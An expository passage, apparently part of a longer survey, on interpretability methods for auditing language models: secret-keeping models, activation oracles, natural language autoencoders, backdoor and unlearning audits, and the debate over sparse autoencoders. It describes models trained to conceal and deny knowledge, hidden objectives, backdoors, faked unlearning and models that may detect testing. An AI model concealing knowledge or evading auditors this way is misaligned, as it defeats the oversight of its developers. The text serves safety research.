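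In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared tools that read a model's internals with tools that only query it. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it.

| Model | Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", that appears in neither its prompt nor its training data | Gives hints about the word without saying it |
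| User Gender | Whether the user is male or female, which it had to infer in training | Fits its advice to that gender |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in the prompt, encoded in Base64 | Follows the instruction without revealing it |

The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required that knowledge. For example, they asked the Taboo model to give a hint about any word it liked, because a model that had learned its secret word should keep choosing that word. The models did about as well on these tasks as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt.

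The researchers told the auditor, a smaller language model, what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the encoded instruction. The researchers varied what else it received.

The most successful query-only method was prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because training had mainly taught the assistant character to keep the secret.

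Among the methods that use internals, the logit lens applies the model's output weights to activations from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The SAE method had to pick out informative latents from a very large number, so it ranked them by

score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1/frequency),

where frequency is the share of all text on which the latent is active. A latent with an average activation of 3 that is active on half of all text scores 3 × 0.69 = 2.1. One with an average of only 1 that is active on a thousandth of text scores 6.9, so the auditor would see it first.

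On ordinary requests, information from the model's internals clearly raised the auditor's success rate in most cases. The same information from the model before it was trained on the secret gave little or no help, so the signal came from the secret. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE latents, which tended to be too broad to identify a secret as specific as a single word.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and its variant succeeded more than 90% of the time on User Gender and Secret Side Constraint. Methods that used the model's internals still beat an auditor who saw only the prompt and reply, but by a smaller margin. Almost nothing worked on Taboo, although prefilling improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

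Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results of methods that read internals by pointing out that a model can refuse to name its secret word without first retrieving it. The word is then in the weights but may not be in the activations. Activations contain only what the model computes on a particular prompt, so anyone who audits a model by reading them has to find a prompt that makes it retrieve the knowledge in question.

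The 90% figure for prefilling is less reassuring than it looks, because prefilling exploits a gap in how these models learned to keep secrets. Better training might close that gap. The researchers say future work should test models with more robust secrecy.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An auditor who uses the logit lens or an SAE must interpret a list, whereas an activation oracle answers questions in plain English. The oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study.

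The question to the oracle contains a placeholder token for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the vector v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), then rescaling v to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives (3, 9). Rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers, or the difference between two vectors.

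Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions the other model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third and largest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. People can produce unlimited examples of the third kind because any text already contains the answers.

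Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models by asking a direct question about each secret. The oracles had seen no examples of such models in training. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. It scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52% for the best such method. It matched or beat the best query-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

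In another test, the researchers trained a model on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave it only the sentence "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but they are good evidence that the oracle reads something from the activations, because the favourite food wasn't in the text and the oracle came from a copy of the model that had never seen the biographies.

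### Fluent answers and how to check them

In most uses, an auditor can't rule out the other explanations so neatly. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on a model reasoning through ordinary problems. About half of 77 answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but invented. For example, while the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

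A correct answer can also mislead in at least two ways. The oracle's training rewards it for reconstructing nearby words, so it may only have done that, and an auditor could have read those words directly. The oracle may also have answered from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked about facts that some Chinese models lie about, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them.

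One experiment tested whether the oracle's answers reflected the model's internal state or only its words. The model received a problem that either included all the necessary information or omitted some of it, such as a swimming pool's length and width. The researchers had the model produce exactly the same words for both versions and gave the oracle the activations on those words. An oracle that read the model's state should have answered differently for the two versions, but it gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases.

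Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame part of this on the training data. Their new questions are about the next part of a model's written reasoning. Another language model chose questions that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the activations. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also argue that accuracy on yes-or-no questions understates the oracles' ability, because the oracles say "No" too often. On one test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but when a true case was paired with a false one, its preference for "Yes" over "No" was higher for the true case in 83% of pairs. This bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Jakkli and colleagues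 used the same kind of measure on their own version of the task and got at most 60%.

A simple check is to ask the same question repeatedly and keep only answers that mostly agree. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6% of the oracle's answers were right. When they required eight out of ten samples to agree, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. In 1,000 cases, an auditor would be left with 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. However, the check catches only errors that vary between samples. Even with more samples, it could miss an error as consistent as one in Jakkli and colleagues' tests, where the oracle was asked what number a model was about to produce and answered "10" whether the correct number was 138 or −8369.

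### Explanations scored by reconstruction

Oracles need training questions with known answers. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, doesn't. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. One language model turns an activation h into a description z, and a second turns the description back into an activation R(z). Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the average of

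‖h − R(z)‖².

The finished versions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries that another model had written, which kept the text in ordinary English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two parts don't seem to rely on a private code.

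In the auditing game, agents using the NLA discovered the model's hidden aim without access to its training data, which agents using the SAE could not do. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of this as a known reward model bias. The NLA's training text had never mentioned the Oxford study.

But the NLA had started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its weights already contained the study. Its descriptions might have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation. One piece of evidence against this is that NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although their weights presumably contained the same information. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but it is very important to anyone who wants to know what the model was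 computing at that moment.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage doesn't mention. The error rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Statements about general themes were more reliable than those about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. These patterns come from claims that people can check against the text. Nobody has established that they hold for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the claims an auditor mostly wants.

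An answer from an oracle or an NLA is a hypothesis, however fluent it is. It can be tested like any other explanation, by changing something and seeing whether the prediction holds. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't name any number, so this is fairly strong evidence that the description had identified a cause of the behaviour. However, the setup was fragile, and the behaviour didn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

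Even a confirmed answer gives only a limited kind of understanding. An auditor can learn from it that the model represents the reward, but not how the model gets from the reward to an even number. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation and call their method a kind of "black-box interpretability".

### Comparing neurons before and after training

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a language model's neurons, which can be used without extra training, are useful for safety work, whatever the outcome of the dispute over how much readable neurons explain. This was the second part of a study of neurons they did in Anthropic's Fellows Program. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat searches by keyword or similarity but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.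 Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They applied this to models with planted backdoors, models in which narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour, and models that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not.

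They also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Developers usually judge it by whether the model fails multiple-choice questions on the subject. But a model could stop choosing the right letter and still give the text of the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

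Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They based this count on output probabilities, so it didn't require reading the internals. Examining neurons helped show how the hiding works. In some models, the training seems to have installed something like a backdoor, which interferes when the hazardous subject comes up. This kind of explanation is useful because a developer can't tell from low test scores whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

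### Planted secrets and ordinary knowledge

The main worry about planted secrets is that they are too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and the original it was trained from on random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the activations of the model trained on cakes, it answered unrelated requests with text resembling a baking manual, even though the web text had nothing to do with cakes.

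An agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The differences probably reveal the subject because of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Broad training, like that used to produce a chat assistant, left little or no such trace, so a tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may only be detecting a signal that ordinary training doesn't leave.

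Jakkli and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. Their oracle was poor at reading a model's reasoning but very good at detecting when they had steered the model faintly towards pirates, even before its text visibly changed. If narrow training works like a constant steering vector, oracles would do well on planted secrets for the same reason.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace, although it can also weaken what the model learns. Cywiński and colleagues did this after methods based on the model's internals looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo model in an earlier draft of their study. In the revised version, those methods mostly failed on Taboo when the prompts asked for the secret directly. The later results are more trustworthy, and they show how much one detail of the training can change how useful a tool appears.

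A larger and more varied set of secrets would reduce the influence of such details. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours. However, models that learn a behaviour from invented documents are easier to audit than models that learn it from demonstrations.

Planted secrets could also be harder to find than other knowledge, because the model is trained not to reveal them, whereas it may have no reason to hide most of what it knows. But the auditors in these experiments usually know what kind of secret to look for, and the secret is always something people can understand without new concepts, such as "gold" or "the user is female". The experiments therefore don't test the hardest part of eliciting latent knowledge, which is distinguishing what a model knows from what people would believe.

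Unlearned models are closer to the real problem, because their hazardous knowledge came from ordinary training and only the concealment was added on purpose. Cases in which nobody planted anything are closer still. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is some of the better evidence that such tools work outside the laboratory, because the researchers guessed the cause before finding confirmation in the training data.

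There is often no such confirmation. The same researchers used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Because a single mention was enough, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts if one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake. It flagged 4% of real coding sessions. However, the measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test. These results support comparisons between evaluations, but they can't establish how often the model actually suspected a test.

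Models also infer things about the people who write to them, and nobody plants this knowledge. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, the essayist Gwern points out that asking a model questions can show that it knows something about an author but can't show that it doesn't. He proposes running many texts by one author through a model and treating the SAE latents that stay active whatever the topic as the model's representation of that person. Researchers could then keep those latents active and ask the model where it comes from or how old it is. For authors whose details are public, they could check the answers and measure how much text the model needs to get them right. The method would inherit the weaknesses of SAEs, since it could miss an inference that has no latent of its own. But it would test, on questions with checkable answers, whether a model's internals reveal knowledge it acquired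 in ordinary training.

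## The dispute over full understanding and practical usefulness

Simple methods have often matched or beaten SAEs at finding what a model hides, as a plain search of the training data did in the auditing game. Three larger comparisons from early 2025 had already started an argument about what interpretability research is for. Some researchers concluded that they should work on practical safety problems with whatever methods work best, while others still aim to understand networks completely.

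### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect when users ask a chatbot for something harmful. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. An ordinary probe could use the whole activation vector, while a sparse probe could use only one or a few SAE latents. The researchers expected sparse probes to generalise better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

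They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks (instructions designed to stop a model from refusing), and the test set used jailbreaks that the training set lacked. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't. For example, a prompt might quote a dangerous request but only ask the model to put it in capital letters.

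The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the test set. The best single latents did worse, although training the SAEs further on chats helped. Groups of five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but generalised worse than the ordinary probe. The researchers had predicted that the groups would generalise better.

SAEs did help the team find an unintended difference between the two classes in the training data. One latent separated the classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This made it harder for SAEs to outperform the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

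In March 2025, the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. It based the decision on this experiment, similar failures reported by other groups, known faults in SAEs such as absorption, and the fact that the few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks.

### Harder conditions and stronger baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on a validation set, as a practitioner might, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on fresh data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average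 than without that option.

The researchers also made the tasks harder in four ways, since knowing the relevant concepts might matter more when the data are poor:

- **Scarce data.** The probes had as few as two training examples.
- **Imbalance.** One of the two answers made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers corrupted up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted inputs.** In eight tasks, the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

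SAE probes did not improve performance on average in any of these conditions. One latent shows how they could fail. It responded to the phrase "living room" and ranked an English sentence containing the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. On French translations this fell to 64%, where chance is 50%, because the latent doesn't respond to the French phrase. The latent's description was accurate, but the latent was narrower than the concept the researchers wanted to detect.

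One apparent success of SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks, and those that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text won on 19.6%. When the researchers also gave ordinary probes a good way to combine information from several tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

SAEs did have an advantage on one dataset with many wrong labels, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of its labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the language models considerably more often than an ordinary probe did, probably because a single latent has little capacity to learn the mistakes in the labels. But the ordinary probe could also find many of the mislabelled sentences.

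### Steering towards a chosen concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they tried to make the model mention it while answering an unrelated request. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request, and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

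3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores nothing.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
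| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its published name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from poorly named latents, since choosing latents with labelled examples raised their score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing them this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was worse than SAEs at steering. A probe's direction only has to separate examples with the concept from examples without it, and later layers may make little use of that direction.

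Defenders of SAEs replied that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that most latents either respond to a concept or promote it in the output, but few do both. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, SAEs outperformed every other activation-editing method at one layer of the larger model and reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, reported further gains from a different selection rule.

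Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named latents using the tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. For several subjects, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each subject, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a published list. The result shows that many latents steer well towards something, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a user chooses. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking a latent's name than for running a product.

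Recent results on detection have been no better for SAEs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with ordinary activations from Gemma-2-27B as a basis for detecting lies. The latents did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a setting where signs of deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. There, the latents improved some probes.

Ordinary probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines. For example, researchers might train a probe to detect the third feature in the triangle that stores three features in two dimensions. Some training inputs have the first and second features, stored as (0.5, 0.87), and the others have the second and third, stored as (−1, 0). An input with the first and third features is stored as (0.5, −0.87), which is equally far from both points.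 A probe whose boundary lies halfway between the two training groups can't classify this input, even though the third feature is present.

Someone who knew all three directions could work out the answer. But in the paper's toy example, even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed on the new combination. A slower method that searches for the best few directions separately for each input succeeded.

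Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restricted probes to a few directions derived from the differences between harmful and harmless personas that a model can adopt. Across ten datasets, these probes generalised better than probes on raw activations. DeepMind's original idea, that a probe generalises better if it can use only relevant concepts, may therefore be right even though SAE latents didn't provide suitable concepts.

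### What a fair test would be

Marks, whose group devised the auditing game, objected that DeepMind's experiment didn't test SAEs in particular. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would let people choose latents by their meaning.

He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. The training data linked profession with gender, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. They could remove this reliance by reading the descriptions of latents and switching off those for gender, without any examples in which gender didn't predict profession. An ordinary probe for gender would have needed such examples.

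A simpler method later did well on the same task by deleting gendered words from the text. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. For example, training might not distinguish an honest model from a human simulator, which reports what people would believe. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often, since researchers could put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

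Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs on different grounds. They argue that the negative results come from tasks in which someone specifies a concept in advance, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, and that SAEs do better when researchers are trying to discover concepts. For instance, to learn which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, researchers can train an SAE on representations of the headlines, pick out the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model name them. In the study that Peng and colleagues describe, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

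A latent doesn't have to be reliable to suggest a useful hypothesis. Once it has suggested that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can test this without the latent by labeling which headlines are about protests. Gaps in what the latent picks up would matter more in a detector, because they would keep causing mistakes.

This explains much of the pattern in the results, and Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also become competitive on known concepts. But finding some unknown concepts doesn't establish that none are left, which is what a safety auditor would need to know. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results thought it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses about a model's behaviour than other techniques do, including some that need only limited access to the model. The hypotheses in the headline study are about headlines and readers,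 so they could all be correct even if the latents didn't match anything the network uses. This kind of success is therefore little evidence that anyone understands the network.

### The case for full understanding

These experiments concern one method, but the argument about whether to seek full understanding is broader. The case for seeking it depends on five premises:

1. Tests of behaviour can't establish that a capable model is safe.
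2. Understanding the model's internals could establish this.
3. Such understanding is attainable.
4. It can arrive before models become dangerous.
5. Present methods lead towards it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the strongest public criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). ARC differs from all of them because it seeks explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can read them.

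| | Behaviour isn't enough | Understanding would be | Attainable | In time | Present methods lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Gao | Yes | It would help a lot | Perhaps | Uncertain | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Partial understanding may do | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disappointing so far |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Not disputed | Not needed | Probably not | No | No |
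| ARC | Yes | Yes, as estimates from weights | Yes, but perhaps unreadable | About a 10% chance | New methods needed |

Amodei compares testing a model's behaviour for deception with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Even if a model isn't deceptive, tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

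This is a good reason to look inside a model, but not by itself a reason to seek full understanding, since a probe for harmful intent also looks inside. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which detects and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons without tracing how the network produces them.

Gao compares understanding a network's internals to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect a running program. Without one, programmers print out a few values at a time and can easily form a wrong picture of the problem. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Both arguments support the claim that understanding would help, but not the stronger claim that it would establish a model's safety.

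The stronger claim underlies what Marks calls "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. The plan requires an explanation with no important gaps. Marks doubts that complete explanations would be much more valuable than rough ones, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. Smith and colleagues also think a decent approximation might be enough to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

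One of Gao's readers argued for more than rough signals, because a model trained until a detector stops flagging it may learn to hide what the detector is meant to find. A developer who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly, and the reader thought a deeper explanation might also be harder for a model to evade. This seems plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence for it.

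**Whether full understanding is attainable.** Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people want explanations to be both detailed and short enough to grasp, and that these goals are incompatible. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could replace the weights, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked just as well. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

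This is a strong argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but few people expect one. Like Lillicrap and Kording's point about incompressible knowledge, it does not rule out a very long explanation that people consult a piece at a time.

A reader of Gao's essay raised a better objection to that possibility. To answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out any hidden mechanism elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The reader mentioned self-repair, in which some parts of a network compensate when others stop working. Suppose one part normally adds 3 to an output, and a backup adds 3 only when the first part is off. Switching off the first part leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it contributes nothing. The reader asked what makes the programme more ambitious than the pragmatic one if people settle for answers that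 are probably right.

Gao answers partly with an experiment in which OpenAI trained transformers with mostly zero weights, so that each part connects to only a few others. Training for sparse weights can favour some arrangements of a network over others. In the toy network that returns the larger of two numbers, each input enters its own place in the residual stream. Rotating the stream by 30 degrees spreads each input over two places, which requires more non-zero connections. Training that favours zeros would therefore favour the unrotated version, which is easier to read.

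Gao reports that about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a simple behaviour in such a model. A well-known 2022 study used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity in an ordinary model, and its explanation left out the MLP blocks. The OpenAI researchers tested their small circuits by replacing every activation outside a circuit with its average over the training text, and the circuit still performed the task. People could often fully understand a circuit in about a day.

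This is good evidence that a language model can have simple circuits, but it is weaker evidence about the models people use, because the researchers had to train new models from scratch. Gao accepts that the method itself can't scale to the most capable models, and that neurons and connections picked at random are much less readable than those in the chosen circuits. He hopes that by fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, researchers would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2. He also thinks they could connect a sparse model to part of an existing model and use it to explain a narrow range of behaviour.

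In 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He proposed that companies assign more researchers to interpretability and that governments restrict chip exports to China, so that democracies could use some of their lead to give interpretability time to catch up.

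Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The published methods, such as attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, are still some way from this. Detecting most problems would also fall well short of establishing that a model is safe. If a model had ten problems and a scan had an independent 90% chance of detecting each one, it would detect all ten only about 35% of the time.

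Supporters of the ambitious programme sometimes reply that AI systems will do much of the research. This could shorten the work considerably, but the same systems could also speed up the development of models that need explaining.

Doubts about the usefulness of interpretability are older than the results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie described how someone at one of his talks had asked what the point of the work was, and he had no good answer. He deliberately overstated his claims in the post to start a discussion, and he acknowledged that most mechanistic interpretability wasn't yet trying to be useful.

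Hendrycks and Hiscott later described the returns as "roughly nonexistent". They cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. A 2020 study found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of the language model Chinchilla. Tracing one behaviour took months, and the resulting explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

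These failures are serious, but not all of them belong to mechanistic interpretability. Saliency maps come from the older field of explainable AI, which never aimed to reconstruct a network's algorithm. The critics' preferred alternative, representation engineering, also had a poor result on AxBench, where its linear artificial tomography method scored 0.127 at steering, below the SAEs' 0.165. But taking the difference between average activations is just as simple and did better than SAEs, so the poor result counts against linear artificial tomography more than against the whole approach.

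Christopher Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining image classifiers to build a better one. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, led to improvements in another kind of language model. These examples are evidence against the claim that interpretability has never been useful. But they are improvements in what models can do, which people can achieve without understanding a model well enough to judge its safety.

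DeepMind's team changed course because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and because most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length or act as agents. The team recommends choosing a practical task that stands in for an important safety problem and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. In October 2026, Nanda didn't think evidence of readable neurons significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton of ARC was even more sceptical about how much of a leading model people understand.

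### Whether success shows understanding

Underneath the dispute is a question about evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really advance understanding, they should improve performance on some task that is hard to fake. Marks replies that a good explanation needn't help with the tasks people have chosen. Both could be right, because a result is informative only to the extent that understanding changes the chance of getting it:

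odds after the result = odds before × P(result | understanding) / P(result | no understanding).

Suppose a researcher thinks an SAE that had found the model's real concepts would have a 70% chance of beating an ordinary probe, and one that hadn't would have a 20% chance. If the SAE loses, the odds that it found the real concepts fall to about 38% of what they were (0.3/0.8). A second researcher, who gives an SAE with the real concepts only a 25% chance of winning, would lower the odds to just 94% of what they were (0.75/0.8). Smith and colleagues began with a view like the first researcher's, and Marks with one like the second's. After the experiment, Smith and colleagues moved some way towards Marks, becoming less sure that even an ideal SAE should generalise better than an ordinary probe.

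The same reasoning makes the steering results weak evidence about understanding, because success at steering is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Prompting works well because developers train models to follow instructions, so a person who understood every neuron might still find it easier to ask for a poem about baseball than to edit the activations. And someone can steer a model well by prompting without knowing anything about its internals.

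A task is better evidence of understanding when people are unlikely to succeed at it without a correct account of the mechanism. One reader of the DeepMind results suggested using SAE latents to predict whether a model would refuse a request. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from a benchmark's. If so, an SAE that captured the model's concept would do worse on the benchmark but better at predicting the model's refusals. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku was a similar test, because only the two-step explanation predicted the answer "Sacramento".

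The two research programmes are closer on this point than their names suggest, since both want measurable tasks. DeepMind's proposed tasks include predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is the kind of what-if question that Woodward expects an explanation to answer. This task tests understanding only if the researchers make the prediction before trying the prompts. Gao would replace a network's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance remains. He says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest such measures. These measures test the mechanism more directly than steering does, but wrong explanations can still pass tests of this kind, as the rival accounts of the permutation networks did.

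For some purposes, a method can be useful even if no one understands why it works. A company that wants to block harmful requests can use DeepMind's ordinary probe this way, as long as the requests resemble those in the tests. But it can't assume that the probe will still work on a new kind of attack or a more capable model. More testing helps if examples of the new conditions are available. If they aren't, the company needs some other reason to expect the probe to keep working.

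An explanation can provide that reason, but only if it identifies what the method depends on. For example, among the networks that learned modular addition, an explanation of the clock algorithm wouldn't have described the pizza networks. But someone who knew that the clock algorithm relies on attention to multiply its inputs could have predicted that it would fail in a network with constant attention, which they couldn't have learned by measuring the original network's accuracy.
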